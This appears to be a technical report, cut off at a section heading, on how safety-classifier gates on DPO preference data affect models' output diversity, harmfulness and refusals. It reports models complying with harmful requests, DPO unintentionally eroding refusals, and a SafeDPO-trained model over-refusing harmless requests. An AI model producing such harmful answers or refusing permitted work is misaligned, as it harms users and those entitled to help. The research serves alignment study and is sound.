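# How safety-filtered preference data affects a language model's diversity, safety and refusals

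## Preference pairs, safety classifiers and the purpose of the gate

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each preference pair, one response is marked chosen and the other rejected, and the model learns to favour the chosen one. Developers use this method to make answers more helpful and to make models decline dangerous requests.

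Before training, some developers run a safety classifier, a model that labels responses safe or unsafe, on the responses they have collected. A rule called the safety gate then uses those labels to admit, drop or relabel responses or preference pairs. The gate is meant to keep the model from learning to prefer harmful text. But it usually acts on responses to harmless prompts too, so it can change what the model learns about ordinary requests, including how many different answers it gives.

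### One prompt, from base model to preference tuning

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) records how versions of one small model, Qwen3-4B, answered the same harmless request, which has many good answers. The user is designing a game in which a human child falls into a magical underground world, and wants a type of monster with a short backstory.

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Ten samples from the base version of Qwen3-4B gave ten different kinds of monster, including a serpent born of dark magic, a glitch left by forgotten technology, a golem and a lich. Several samples were clumsy answers that began by adding instructions to the request, as if the user were still typing.

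In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on prompts paired with good responses, so that it answers prompts instead of continuing them. Some developers then go straight to direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The Japanese LLM-jp project used these two stages and no reinforcement learning, according to its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). Samuel and colleagues used the released "instruct" version of Qwen3-4B, which had already been through its developer's full post-training, so its samples don't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The ten samples gave six names, including Hollow Echo and Glimmermaw, to nearly the same creature, a translucent child-spirit formed from the emotions of a lost child.

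To build preference pairs, a developer runs a model several times on each prompt. Samuel and colleagues drew 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the instruct model for each of 5,535 prompts. These prompts did not include the monster request, which comes from a test set called NoveltyBench, but many also asked for brainstorming or creative writing. A safety classifier labeled each response together with its prompt, and the researchers dropped the unsafe responses before pairing the rest. In the plain DPO run that they used for comparison, a reward model scored how well each response followed the instruction, and the higher-scoring response in a pair became the chosen one. For the monster request, both responses in such a pair would be safe, and a polished one about a child-spirit might be chosen over a rambling one about a golem.

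After that DPO run, ten samples used eight different names, but all ten again described a translucent child-spirit. Most of the narrowing in this case happened before the extra round of DPO. Ten samples from one prompt illustrate the problem but are too few to measure it.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older method, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, developers first train a reward model on the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with a high reward. DPO replaces both steps with one loss, a number that training tries to make small. The loss for a whole dataset is the average over its preference pairs, and for one pair it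 is:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $s(y)$ is positive if training has made response $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has made it less likely.
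- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from which DPO measures how far training has moved. It is normally the model with which the DPO run began.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
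- $\beta$ is a positive number, set by the developer, that controls how closely the model stays to the reference model.

The fraction in $s$ compares the current model with the model at the start of training. At the first step it equals 1 for both responses, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting. With $\beta$ at 0.03, the value that Samuel and colleagues used for Qwen3-4B, the same shift lowers the loss only to 0.673. To reach 0.626 at that setting, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one would have to grow about a hundredfold instead of fourfold. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its reference.

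The updates raise the probability of chosen responses relative to that of rejected ones, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Only the gap counts: a chosen response can itself become less likely, so long as the rejected one loses proportionally more. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from an older objective: maximise reward, minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the model and the reference model. One stated purpose of that penalty is to preserve variety and stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The best possible solution to the objective has a simple form:

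$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and both probabilities are for the same prompt. In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward. If the reference model almost never produces a golem, the tuned model will rarely do so either, unless golems earn a very high reward. And a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences: a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the relative odds by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by 28 when it is 0.03. A real training run only approximates this solution, but the formula makes it clear that DPO can narrow a model's answers even when every response in the data is harmless.

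The DPO loss has no term for harm, so any information about what is safe has to come from the data. If one set of bomb-making instructions is clearer than another, the two make a valid preference pair, and DPO will train on them exactly as it trains on two texts about monsters.

### What a safety classifier receives and returns

Llama Guard is the best-known purpose-built classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, made it by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter language model for this one job. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, of which three quarters went into the fine-tuning and the rest into evaluation. Its input has four parts:

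- a numbered list of risk categories, with a description of what is and is not allowed in each;
- an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's response;
- the conversation;
- the format for the answer.

The output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", the next line lists the categories violated. The probability of that first word serves as a score, so a developer can set a stricter or looser cut-off. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model tells him to steal one from a zoo. The question counts as safe and the response as unsafe, which is why classifying prompts and classifying responses are separate tasks.

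Later classifiers return more than a safe or unsafe label. WildGuard, according to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), detects malicious prompts, harmful responses and refusals together. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team presented in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also flags refusals and adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. Developers can count controversial responses as safe or unsafe, and when they use the classifier as a gate, that choice determines whether those responses enter the training data.

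The alternative is a general model with a judging prompt. Samuel and colleagues used gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Their prompt defines "unsafe" in one sentence, gives four worked examples and tells the model to answer Yes or No. It has no categories or severity levels. This kind of judge needs no extra training, and a developer can change the policy by rewriting the prompt.

Rewriting a safety judge's prompt may do little to change its labels. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, three of them purpose-built, under altered policies. One policy declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. On a multilingual test set, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels to follow the new policies, but they changed only 5% on average. When the researchers kept the definitions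 but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges followed the changes more than twice as well. This suggests that the words "safe" and "unsafe" make the judges fall back on a boundary fixed in training. The main tests used users' prompts, but the researchers report the same pattern for responses. A developer who writes a policy into a gate's judging prompt may therefore be filtering largely by the policy of the company that trained the judge.

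Neither general models nor safety classifiers are clearly more accurate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 200 responses. Two general models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the human labels on 93% and 82% of the responses, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, agreed on 84.5%.

### Why developers gate preference data

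The simplest reason for a gate is that sampled responses can be harmful, and how often they are depends on where they come from. Samuel and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-4B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The base version gave a harmful answer to 41% of them and the instruct version to 4%. The Qwen team found unsafe output from safety-trained models so rare that it used base models to generate examples for its classifier. A gate should therefore have little to catch when a developer samples only from a well-behaved model on harmless prompts. A developer who samples from the base model to get a wider range of responses will also get harmful ones more often.

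The other reason is that "chosen" means only the better of two responses, and both may be bad. In the harmless part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of the most widely used collections of preference pairs, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two responses, leaving the other as the chosen one. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the chosen conversations for *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They judged 43.7% harmful, chosen only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for instance by repeating the question. The remaining 11.8% were what one would want from a safe assistant.

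Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset, where GPT-4o-mini labelled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In one case, a user asks how to hide a licence plate in order to take petrol without paying, and the chosen response offers advice on hiding it. In the Helpful and Harmless data, GPT-4o-mini labelled only 6.6% of chosen responses unsafe, far below the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues found. The two figures cover different samples. Chehbouni and colleagues read only the harmless part, while Kumar and colleagues took single-turn conversations and used an automated judge whose errors, in their own check, were almost all missed harm. Kumar and colleagues found a different problem in this data, where 87.2% of the *rejected* responses were safe, so training on the unfiltered pairs could teach a model to prefer compliance to refusal. They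 kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840.

Some datasets avoid the confusion by storing the two kinds of judgement separately. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), BeaverTails records which response in each pair is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe at all. Where such labels are missing, a classifier can supply them. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) gives the usual argument for then discarding pairs whose chosen response is still unsafe, which is that the model would otherwise learn only to rank harmful outputs. Another option is to generate the safe response deliberately. For the safety pairs in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers used a system prompt (a standing instruction) to make their own model refuse, and marked that refusal as chosen.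 The same DPO stage also trained the model on open-ended writing such as stories, so both kinds of data updated the same weights.

There is a strong argument that gating improves the data, but it is harder to say how much it improves the trained model. Kumar and colleagues, for example, trained all the methods in their main comparison on the filtered pairs, so their results cannot show what the filtering contributed. A safety gate also leaves some bad data in place. Most of the failed answers that Chehbouni and colleagues counted would presumably pass a safety classifier, because repeating a question is harmless.

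### Three things called diversity

Writers on this subject use "diversity" in at least three senses. The first is the range of topics that the training prompts cover, such as games, recipes, chemistry and law. The second is the variety of answers to each prompt in the training data. The third, output diversity, is how much the trained model's answers differ in content when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. The main question about safety gates concerns output diversity.

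A gate removes some of the training responses. It can also reduce the variety of prompts, if a prompt loses so many candidate responses that the developer drops it. It can change the diversity of the model's outputs only indirectly, through training, and experiments are needed to measure how much. Even a model trained on thousands of different prompts can invent the same monster every time it is asked for one.

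*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives evidence that the responses matter. It compares two training lines of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the Think line learned from the responses of two teacher models, while the Instruct line learned from a broader mix of sources. After that stage, Think had lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, and Instruct had lost 38%. DPO then reduced diversity by a further 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap after fine-tuning to the similarity of the two teachers' responses, not to overlap among prompts. The comparison did not test a safety gate, and it is confounded because the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and its data differed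 in other ways too.

They also found that, on story prompts, the finished Think model used a more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were much more alike in meaning. The monster results show the same pattern, with plain DPO producing more names than the instruct model but no new kind of creature.

The rest of this report first explains how a gate uses a classifier's labels to decide which pairs to admit. It then covers how filtering affects the variety of training responses, and through them output diversity, and which harmless responses a classifier removes by mistake. Next it discusses what a safe-response rate measures, how much one can conclude from it, and what happens when a developer filters for safety first and then selects for diversity. Finally, it examines when preference tuning makes a model less safe, when it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and how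 much of any such change can be traced to the gate itself, given that few experiments have varied the gate alone.

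## How the gate decides which pairs are admitted

Once a safety classifier has labelled both responses in a preference pair, there are four possible results. Both may be safe, both may be unsafe, or there may be one of each, with either the safe or the unsafe response as the preferred one. A gating rule fixes what happens in each case. Published methods use four main rules:

- The both-safe rule removes every unsafe response, and the developer then pairs the rest on another criterion, such as quality.
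- The safe-over-unsafe rule admits a pair only if the chosen response is safe and the rejected one unsafe.
- The risk-gap rule uses scores instead of labels. The chosen response must have a low risk score, and the two scores must differ by a minimum amount.
- The swap rule reverses a pair if the preferred response is unsafe and the other one safe, and drops it if both are unsafe.

These rules admit very different amounts of the same data. Kumar and colleagues used the safe-over-unsafe rule to build their filtered set, which they named PiKacHHU. It holds 11.8% of the 92,840 original pairs: 16.0% of the 43,452 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 8.0% of the 49,388 from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of chosen responses were unsafe and only 2.1% of rejected ones safe. In the Helpful and Harmless data, the figures were 6.6% and 87.2%. From these numbers one can work out by subtraction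 roughly how many pairs of each type there were, and what the other label-based rules would have done with them:

| Preferred response / other response | Share of all pairs | Both-safe rule | Safe-over-unsafe rule | Swap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / safe | 46% | keep | drop | keep |
| Safe / unsafe | 12% | drop | keep | keep |
| Unsafe / safe | 1% | drop | drop | swap |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 41% | drop | drop | drop |
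| Total admitted | | 46% | 12% | 59% |

Most of the pairs that the gate rejected did not compare a safe response with an unsafe one. About 82% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF had two unsafe responses, while about 85% of those in the Helpful and Harmless data had two safe ones. Pairs that preferred an unsafe response to a safe one made up only about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.8% of the Helpful and Harmless data, although Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted.

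### Keeping only safe responses

Samuel and colleagues used the both-safe rule, removing unsafe candidates before they chose any pairs. This rule suits a developer who wants to train for something other than safety, because any criterion can decide between the remaining responses. It also keeps flagged text out of training, even as the rejected response.

The drawback follows from the DPO loss, in which each term compares a chosen response with a rejected one. The both-safe rule admits a pair only if both responses are safe, so no term compares a safe response with an unsafe one. The model therefore doesn't learn from these pairs that a harmful answer is worse than a harmless one.

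Some pairs of safe responses favour compliance over refusal. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one politely declines. Neither reveals the address, so a classifier could reasonably pass both, and DPO would then train the model to agree instead of declining.

Even a pair that has nothing to do with harm can change the probability of a harmful answer, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A user asks how to open a locked car, and the model has only four possible responses:

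- a detailed guide to getting roadside help, which is the chosen response;
- a one-line suggestion to call a locksmith, which is the rejected response;
- instructions for breaking into a stranger's car;
- a refusal.

Assume the simplest possible model, which stores a separate score, or logit, for each response. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A DPO step on this pair raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the other two alone. If training moves each of the two logits by 0.5, the result depends on where the responses started:

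| Response | Rare response chosen: before | After | Common response chosen: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, safe | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.50 | 0.642 |
| Rejected, safe | 0.50 | 0.349 | 0.10 | 0.047 |
| Unsafe | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.10 | 0.078 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.346 | 0.30 | 0.233 |

When the chosen response starts rare, the unsafe response's probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.115, although that response was never in the training data. The common rejected response loses more probability than the chosen one gains, and the other two responses gain the difference. When the chosen response is already common, it gains probability from all the others, and the unsafe response's probability falls to about 0.078.

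If training moves each logit by $\delta$, the unsafe response becomes more likely exactly when

$$p_{\text{rejected}} > e^{\delta}\, p_{\text{chosen}}$$

where both probabilities are those before training. With $\delta$ at 0.5, the rejected response must start out more than 1.65 times as likely as the chosen one. The effect is also limited. From the starting values in the first case, the unsafe response never gets above 0.118, and it drops back below 0.10 once $\delta$ passes 1.6. A developer who marks unusual answers as chosen in order to restore variety will often start from this kind of case.

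In both cases the refusal stays three times as likely as the unsafe response. In this toy model, training on the other two responses cannot change that ratio.

The toy model's main omission is generalisation between responses. A real language model uses the same weights to produce every response, rather than a separate logit for each. An update that makes one careful answer more likely may therefore make other careful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely, or it may do the reverse. The toy model also has only one prompt and four responses, and its chosen response always gains probability, whereas in real DPO runs the chosen response often loses some.

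Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where that lost probability goes. In one experiment they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, while that of "Yes" rose. They trace the effect to similarity: the more alike the two responses are inside the model, the more an update against the rejected one also pulls down the chosen one. Their measure of similarity is

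$$\text{CHES} = H^{+}\cdot H^{-} - \lVert H^{+}\rVert^{2}$$

where $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the words, or parts of words, of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means a more similar pair.

The problem also appeared with full-length responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to strengthen its refusals of unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a rule that admits pairs when both responses are safe would have admitted these. Removing the pairs whose responses were most similar, as measured by their CHES scores, prevented the drop.

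### Requiring a safe response over an unsafe one

The safe-over-unsafe rule adds the missing comparison between safe and unsafe responses. Suppose the refusal in the toy example is chosen and the break-in instructions are rejected. The same shift of 0.5 then cuts the probability of the instructions from 0.10 to 0.053, raises that of the refusal from 0.30 to 0.43, and lowers the combined probability of the two harmless answers from 0.60 to 0.52. The model's alternative to the harmful answer therefore depends on which response the developer marks as chosen. The rule also drops every pair of safe responses, so the model can't learn from the admitted pairs which safe answer is better.

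Finding enough mixed pairs, with one safe and one unsafe response, is difficult in practice. If a share $a$ of a model's responses are safe, and the labels of two responses to the same prompt are independent, then a random pair is mixed with probability $2a(1-a)$. The instruct version of Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 4% of HarmBench requests, and the base version to 41%, so about 8% and 48% of their pairs would be mixed. Mixed pairs will usually be rarer than this because the two responses often share a label, as they did in most of the pairs that Kumar and colleagues examined.

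One solution is to take the two responses from different models. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, did this for harmful requests. The chosen response came from a model with safety training and the rejected one from a model that complied too readily. They kept a pair only if Llama Guard 3 labelled the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. But responses from two models may also differ in length, tone or vocabulary, and DPO trains on all those differences.

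Pairs of this type can teach refusal to a model that rarely refuses. Kumar and colleagues started with three models of eight or nine billion parameters, in versions without their built-in safety training. On three sets of harmful requests, these models gave harmful answers about 85% of the time on average. After standard DPO on PiKacHHU, the average fell to 23.5%.

Kumar and colleagues also built a second, larger corpus from BeaverTails, which did worse than PiKacHHU. They matched every safe response to a prompt with every unsafe response to it, up to 50 pairs per prompt. This gave 45,175 pairs, about four times as many as PiKacHHU, but only 4,617 different prompts. After standard DPO on this corpus, Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers 72% of the time, compared with 22% after PiKacHHU. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 59% and 38%. The trained models also ranked only about 62% of held-out BeaverTails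 pairs correctly, compared with almost 90% for PiKacHHU. The researchers suspect this is because the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. Repeated prompts and responses may also have contributed.

The rule also needs the classifier to label both responses correctly. When Kumar and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels, human annotators found harm in 13 of the 100 responses it had labelled safe, but judged only one of the 100 it had labelled unsafe to be harmless. The sample was models' answers to harmful requests, so the error rates on training data may differ. Still, the result suggests that in admitted pairs, the rejected response's "unsafe" label is more reliable than the chosen response's "safe" label.

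A model can also learn to rank such pairs without changing its behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. Training scores were good, but the model still complied when it wrote its own answers. The developers attribute this to the model's strong tendency to comply and to the small dataset. The models that Kumar and colleagues used had learned to refuse before that training was removed, which may have made refusal easier to restore.

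### Requiring a minimum gap in risk

A safe or unsafe label hides how far apart two responses are. One may fall just below the classifier's cut-off and the other just above it, and the safe-over-unsafe rule would treat them like a polite refusal and a death threat. Arif and colleagues therefore used scores for two of their three tasks, reducing toxic language and reducing gender bias. They wanted to "patch" released models with a short trained prefix that steers the model while its own weights stay fixed. Their general rule has two conditions:

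$$S(y_w) < \tau_{\text{winner}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |S(y_l) - S(y_w)| > \tau_{\text{margin}}$$

where $S$ is a risk score, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first condition excludes pairs whose chosen response is itself unsafe, and the second removes pairs that differ too little to give a clear signal.

For toxic language they used Perspective API, an automatic scoring service from Google, whose scores run from 0 to 1. They set the limit for the chosen response at 0.5 and the minimum gap at 0.3. The following pairs, with invented scores, show how this differs from a rule based on labels:

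| Chosen score | Rejected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | admitted |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | dropped, because the gap is only 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | dropped, because the chosen response is too toxic |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | admitted, although both scores are below 0.5 |

With a single cut-off at 0.5, the safe-over-unsafe rule would have admitted the pair with scores of 0.45 and 0.70 and dropped the one with 0.10 and 0.45. A risk-gap rule, by contrast, can teach a model to prefer a very mild response to a somewhat rude one. But it removes pairs with similar scores, which would show the model where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

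Because the formula uses the absolute size of the gap, it would also admit a pair whose chosen response has a toxicity score of 0.45 and whose rejected response has a score of 0.05, which would teach the model to be more toxic. A developer should fix this before copying the formula. Arif and colleagues made such pairs unlikely by sampling 25 responses per prompt from the original model and 25 from a detoxified one, then using the detoxified model's least toxic response as the chosen one.

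For gender bias, they required a gap of at least 0.1 on a score with two equally weighted parts. One part counts gendered words in the text, and the other measures how much more likely the model is to continue with a pronoun of one gender than the other. A risk-gap rule therefore works for any property a developer can score, but each scale needs its own threshold.

With Llama-2-7B, the patches cut the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts from 99.2% to 12.5%. It is unclear how much the filters contributed. Arif and colleagues call them essential, but the ablations in their main text vary $\beta$ and the prefix's length and starting values, not the filters.

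The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* also describes using safety scores, but only to rank candidate responses. A judge model scored each candidate's safety from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring candidate became the chosen response, and up to two of the lowest-scoring ones became rejected responses. If the best candidate scored 2 and the worst scored 1, this procedure alone would still choose the one that scored 2.

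They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to write longer or shorter answers. In safety data, a length limit like this also removes some very clear safe-over-unsafe pairs, such as a one-sentence refusal paired with a page of dangerous instructions.

### Swapping the labels

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use data that records which of two responses is more helpful and whether each is safe. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they keep the pair but swap the labels, so that the safe response becomes the chosen one. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They leave all other pairs unchanged.

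In the toy example, suppose the model produces the unsafe break-in instructions with probability 0.10 and the locksmith suggestion with probability 0.50, but annotators preferred the unsafe response. Training on the pair as labeled raises the probability of the unsafe response to 0.19. Dropping the pair leaves it at 0.10, and swapping the labels lowers it to 0.047.

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the swap from a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. In the formula for DPO's ideal model, this multiplies the weight of each unsafe response by $e^{-C/\beta}$ and leaves the weights of safe ones unchanged. With $C$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty cuts the probability of an unsafe response relative to a safe one by a factor of about 22,000. An unsafe response can still have the higher net reward if its advantage in helpfulness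 is greater than $C$. If $C$ is larger than any such advantage, the safe response always wins, and swapping the labels has the same effect. The swap therefore means that no gain in helpfulness can make up for an unsafe label, however mild the harm.

Both methods drop pairs of unsafe responses for the same reason. With a large $C$, the ideal model gives almost no probability to either response, so their order hardly matters. But a model in training may still produce both, and dropping the pair does nothing to make either less likely.

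Nguyen and colleagues could have put a large $C$ directly into the loss, but this made training numerically unstable. They therefore rearrange the data and keep only a moderate penalty in the loss. SafeDPO has the same combination, and its loss for a pair of a safe chosen and an unsafe rejected response is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,] - \Delta\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is a safety margin. For two safe responses the margin is zero, and the loss is that of ordinary DPO. In ordinary DPO, a pair loses influence as the model learns to rank it correctly. With $\Delta$ at 10 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the values in the main experiments, a pair keeps more than half of its maximum influence until the odds of the safe response against the unsafe one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. That is less absurd than it sounds, because the probability of a long response is the product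 of hundreds of smaller ones. The margin can still be too large, and at 50 the model became less helpful.

Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with simpler ways of preparing the same data, about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each version and used one automatic scorer for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. On the helpfulness scale, 0 is the model before preference tuning and 10 is the model after ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels. With the safety margin at 10 for every version, the results were:

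| Training pairs | Harmless responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, more helpful response chosen | 51.6% | 9.2 |
| Only pairs whose more helpful response is safe | 62.1% | 8.8 |
| All pairs, more harmless response chosen | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 4.9 |

This experiment is one of the few that change little besides the gate. SafeDPO trains on every pair in the filtered set plus the swapped pairs, so the rise from 62.1% to 97.2% must come from the swapped pairs. Those pairs add direct comparisons between safe and unsafe responses, but they also add training steps.

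Kim and colleagues conclude that simple filtering is insufficient. Their experiment supports this for the filter they tested, which also admitted pairs in which both responses were safe. Harmful answers fell sharply after Kumar and colleagues used a stricter filter, although their models and tests were different.

Swapping makes a classifier's mistakes more damaging. If the classifier flags a good answer as unsafe, a rule that drops the pair loses one example, but the swap rule trains the model against the good answer. The model trained with SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 0.4% for the model trained on the filtered pairs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict ban on unsafe responses.

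### Choosing pairs for coverage

All four rules apply to each pair separately, so they can admit thousands of pairs from which the model learns nearly the same thing. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) instead selected pairs as a set, keeping 30,000 (11.6%) of 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets. Their method uses no safety labels, so it is not a safety gate and can admit a pair of two unsafe responses. It aims for variety among training pairs, which is different from output diversity.

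The method represents each pair as a direction. It runs both responses through a language model, averages the model's internal vectors for each response, and subtracts the rejected response's average from the chosen response's average. Two pairs that contrast a refusal with bomb-making instructions should point in similar directions, while a pair about privacy may point in a different one. The largest dataset supplies a common set of main directions, and each other dataset adds those that the largest one lacks.

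The selection then adds one pair at a time, favoring strong signals that don't repeat each other. It scores the selected pairs by the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two pairs of strength 1 with similarity $k$, the determinant is $1-k^2$. This is 0.99 when the similarity is 0.1 and 0.19 when it is 0.9, so near-copies score much lower.

Zhang and colleagues measured robustness as the average share of attacks that a model resisted in four tests of harmful requests:

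| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 74.6% | 61.6% |
| 30,000 random pairs | 81.1% | 69.2% |
| 30,000 pairs chosen by DOG-DPO | 96.6% | 77.3% |
| All 259,000 pairs | 97.7% | 74.4% |

For Llama, the selected pairs did almost as well as the full set, and for Gemma they did slightly better. The large gap between selected and random pairs suggests that the choice of safety data can matter more than the amount.

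The researchers also varied how much weight the selection gave to a pair's strength, meaning how much its two responses differ inside the model. When they selected by strength alone, the success rate of attacks from the WildJailbreak test set rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. They explain that the strongest pairs are mostly easy and alike. A gap in risk scores measures something different, but a developer who sets a high minimum gap could also end up with a training set full of obvious contrasts and few difficult ones.

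## How filtering changes the variety of responses

Removing responses from a set usually makes it less varied, but not always. If a model gives the same harmful answer half the time, dropping that answer leaves a more even mix. The result also depends on the measure of variety, because common measures can move in opposite directions on the same responses.

### Ways to measure variety

The simplest measure of variety is distinct_k, the number of different answers among k samples from one prompt. The score depends on the rule for when two answers count as different. For example, the ten monsters that Qwen3-4B invented after plain DPO score 8 when counted by name and 1 when counted by kind of creature.

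Mean embedding distance needs no such rule. A separate model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The measure is the average distance over all pairs of responses:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $\cos(e_i, e_j)$ is the similarity between the embeddings of responses $i$ and $j$. It is 1 for identical responses and about 0 for unrelated ones, so $D$ runs from 0 (no variety) to about 1.

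The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. One arranges them in a k-by-k matrix, divides the matrix by k and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which show how evenly the responses spread over independent directions of meaning:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all k responses are identical and k if they are all unrelated.

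N-gram measures look only at wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or parts of words. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues used a corrected version called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams:

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

$U$ is the number of distinct n-grams among all $T$ n-grams. The denominator is the number of distinct n-grams expected from $T$ random draws out of $V$ equally likely options.

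Two sets of responses can have the same mean distance but different Vendi scores and distinct_10 values. Suppose a model writes ten stories, five copies of one and five copies of an unrelated one. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have distance 1 and the rest have distance 0, so the mean distance is 0.56. The Vendi score and distinct_10 are both 2. Now suppose that all ten stories are different, each at a distance of 0.56 from every other. The mean distance is the same, but the Vendi score is 6 and distinct_10 is 10.

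Diversity measures give more conflicting results on real models. In Karouzos and colleagues' story test, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the base version of Olmo 3 to 0.80 in the finetuned Think model, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score also fell, from 6.9 to 2.6, but it uses the same embeddings, so it doesn't independently confirm the drop. A measure based on whether the stories imply or contradict one another barely changed. The base model's n-gram score may have been low because the model repeated phrases within and across its answers.

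Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found a similar gap between variety in wording and variety in meaning. Liu drew ten answers from the instruct version of Qwen3-14B to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when grouped by shared pairs of letters, and for 79% when grouped by embeddings. On 322 questions, the answers varied in wording but not in meaning.

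### What a gate does to the responses to one prompt

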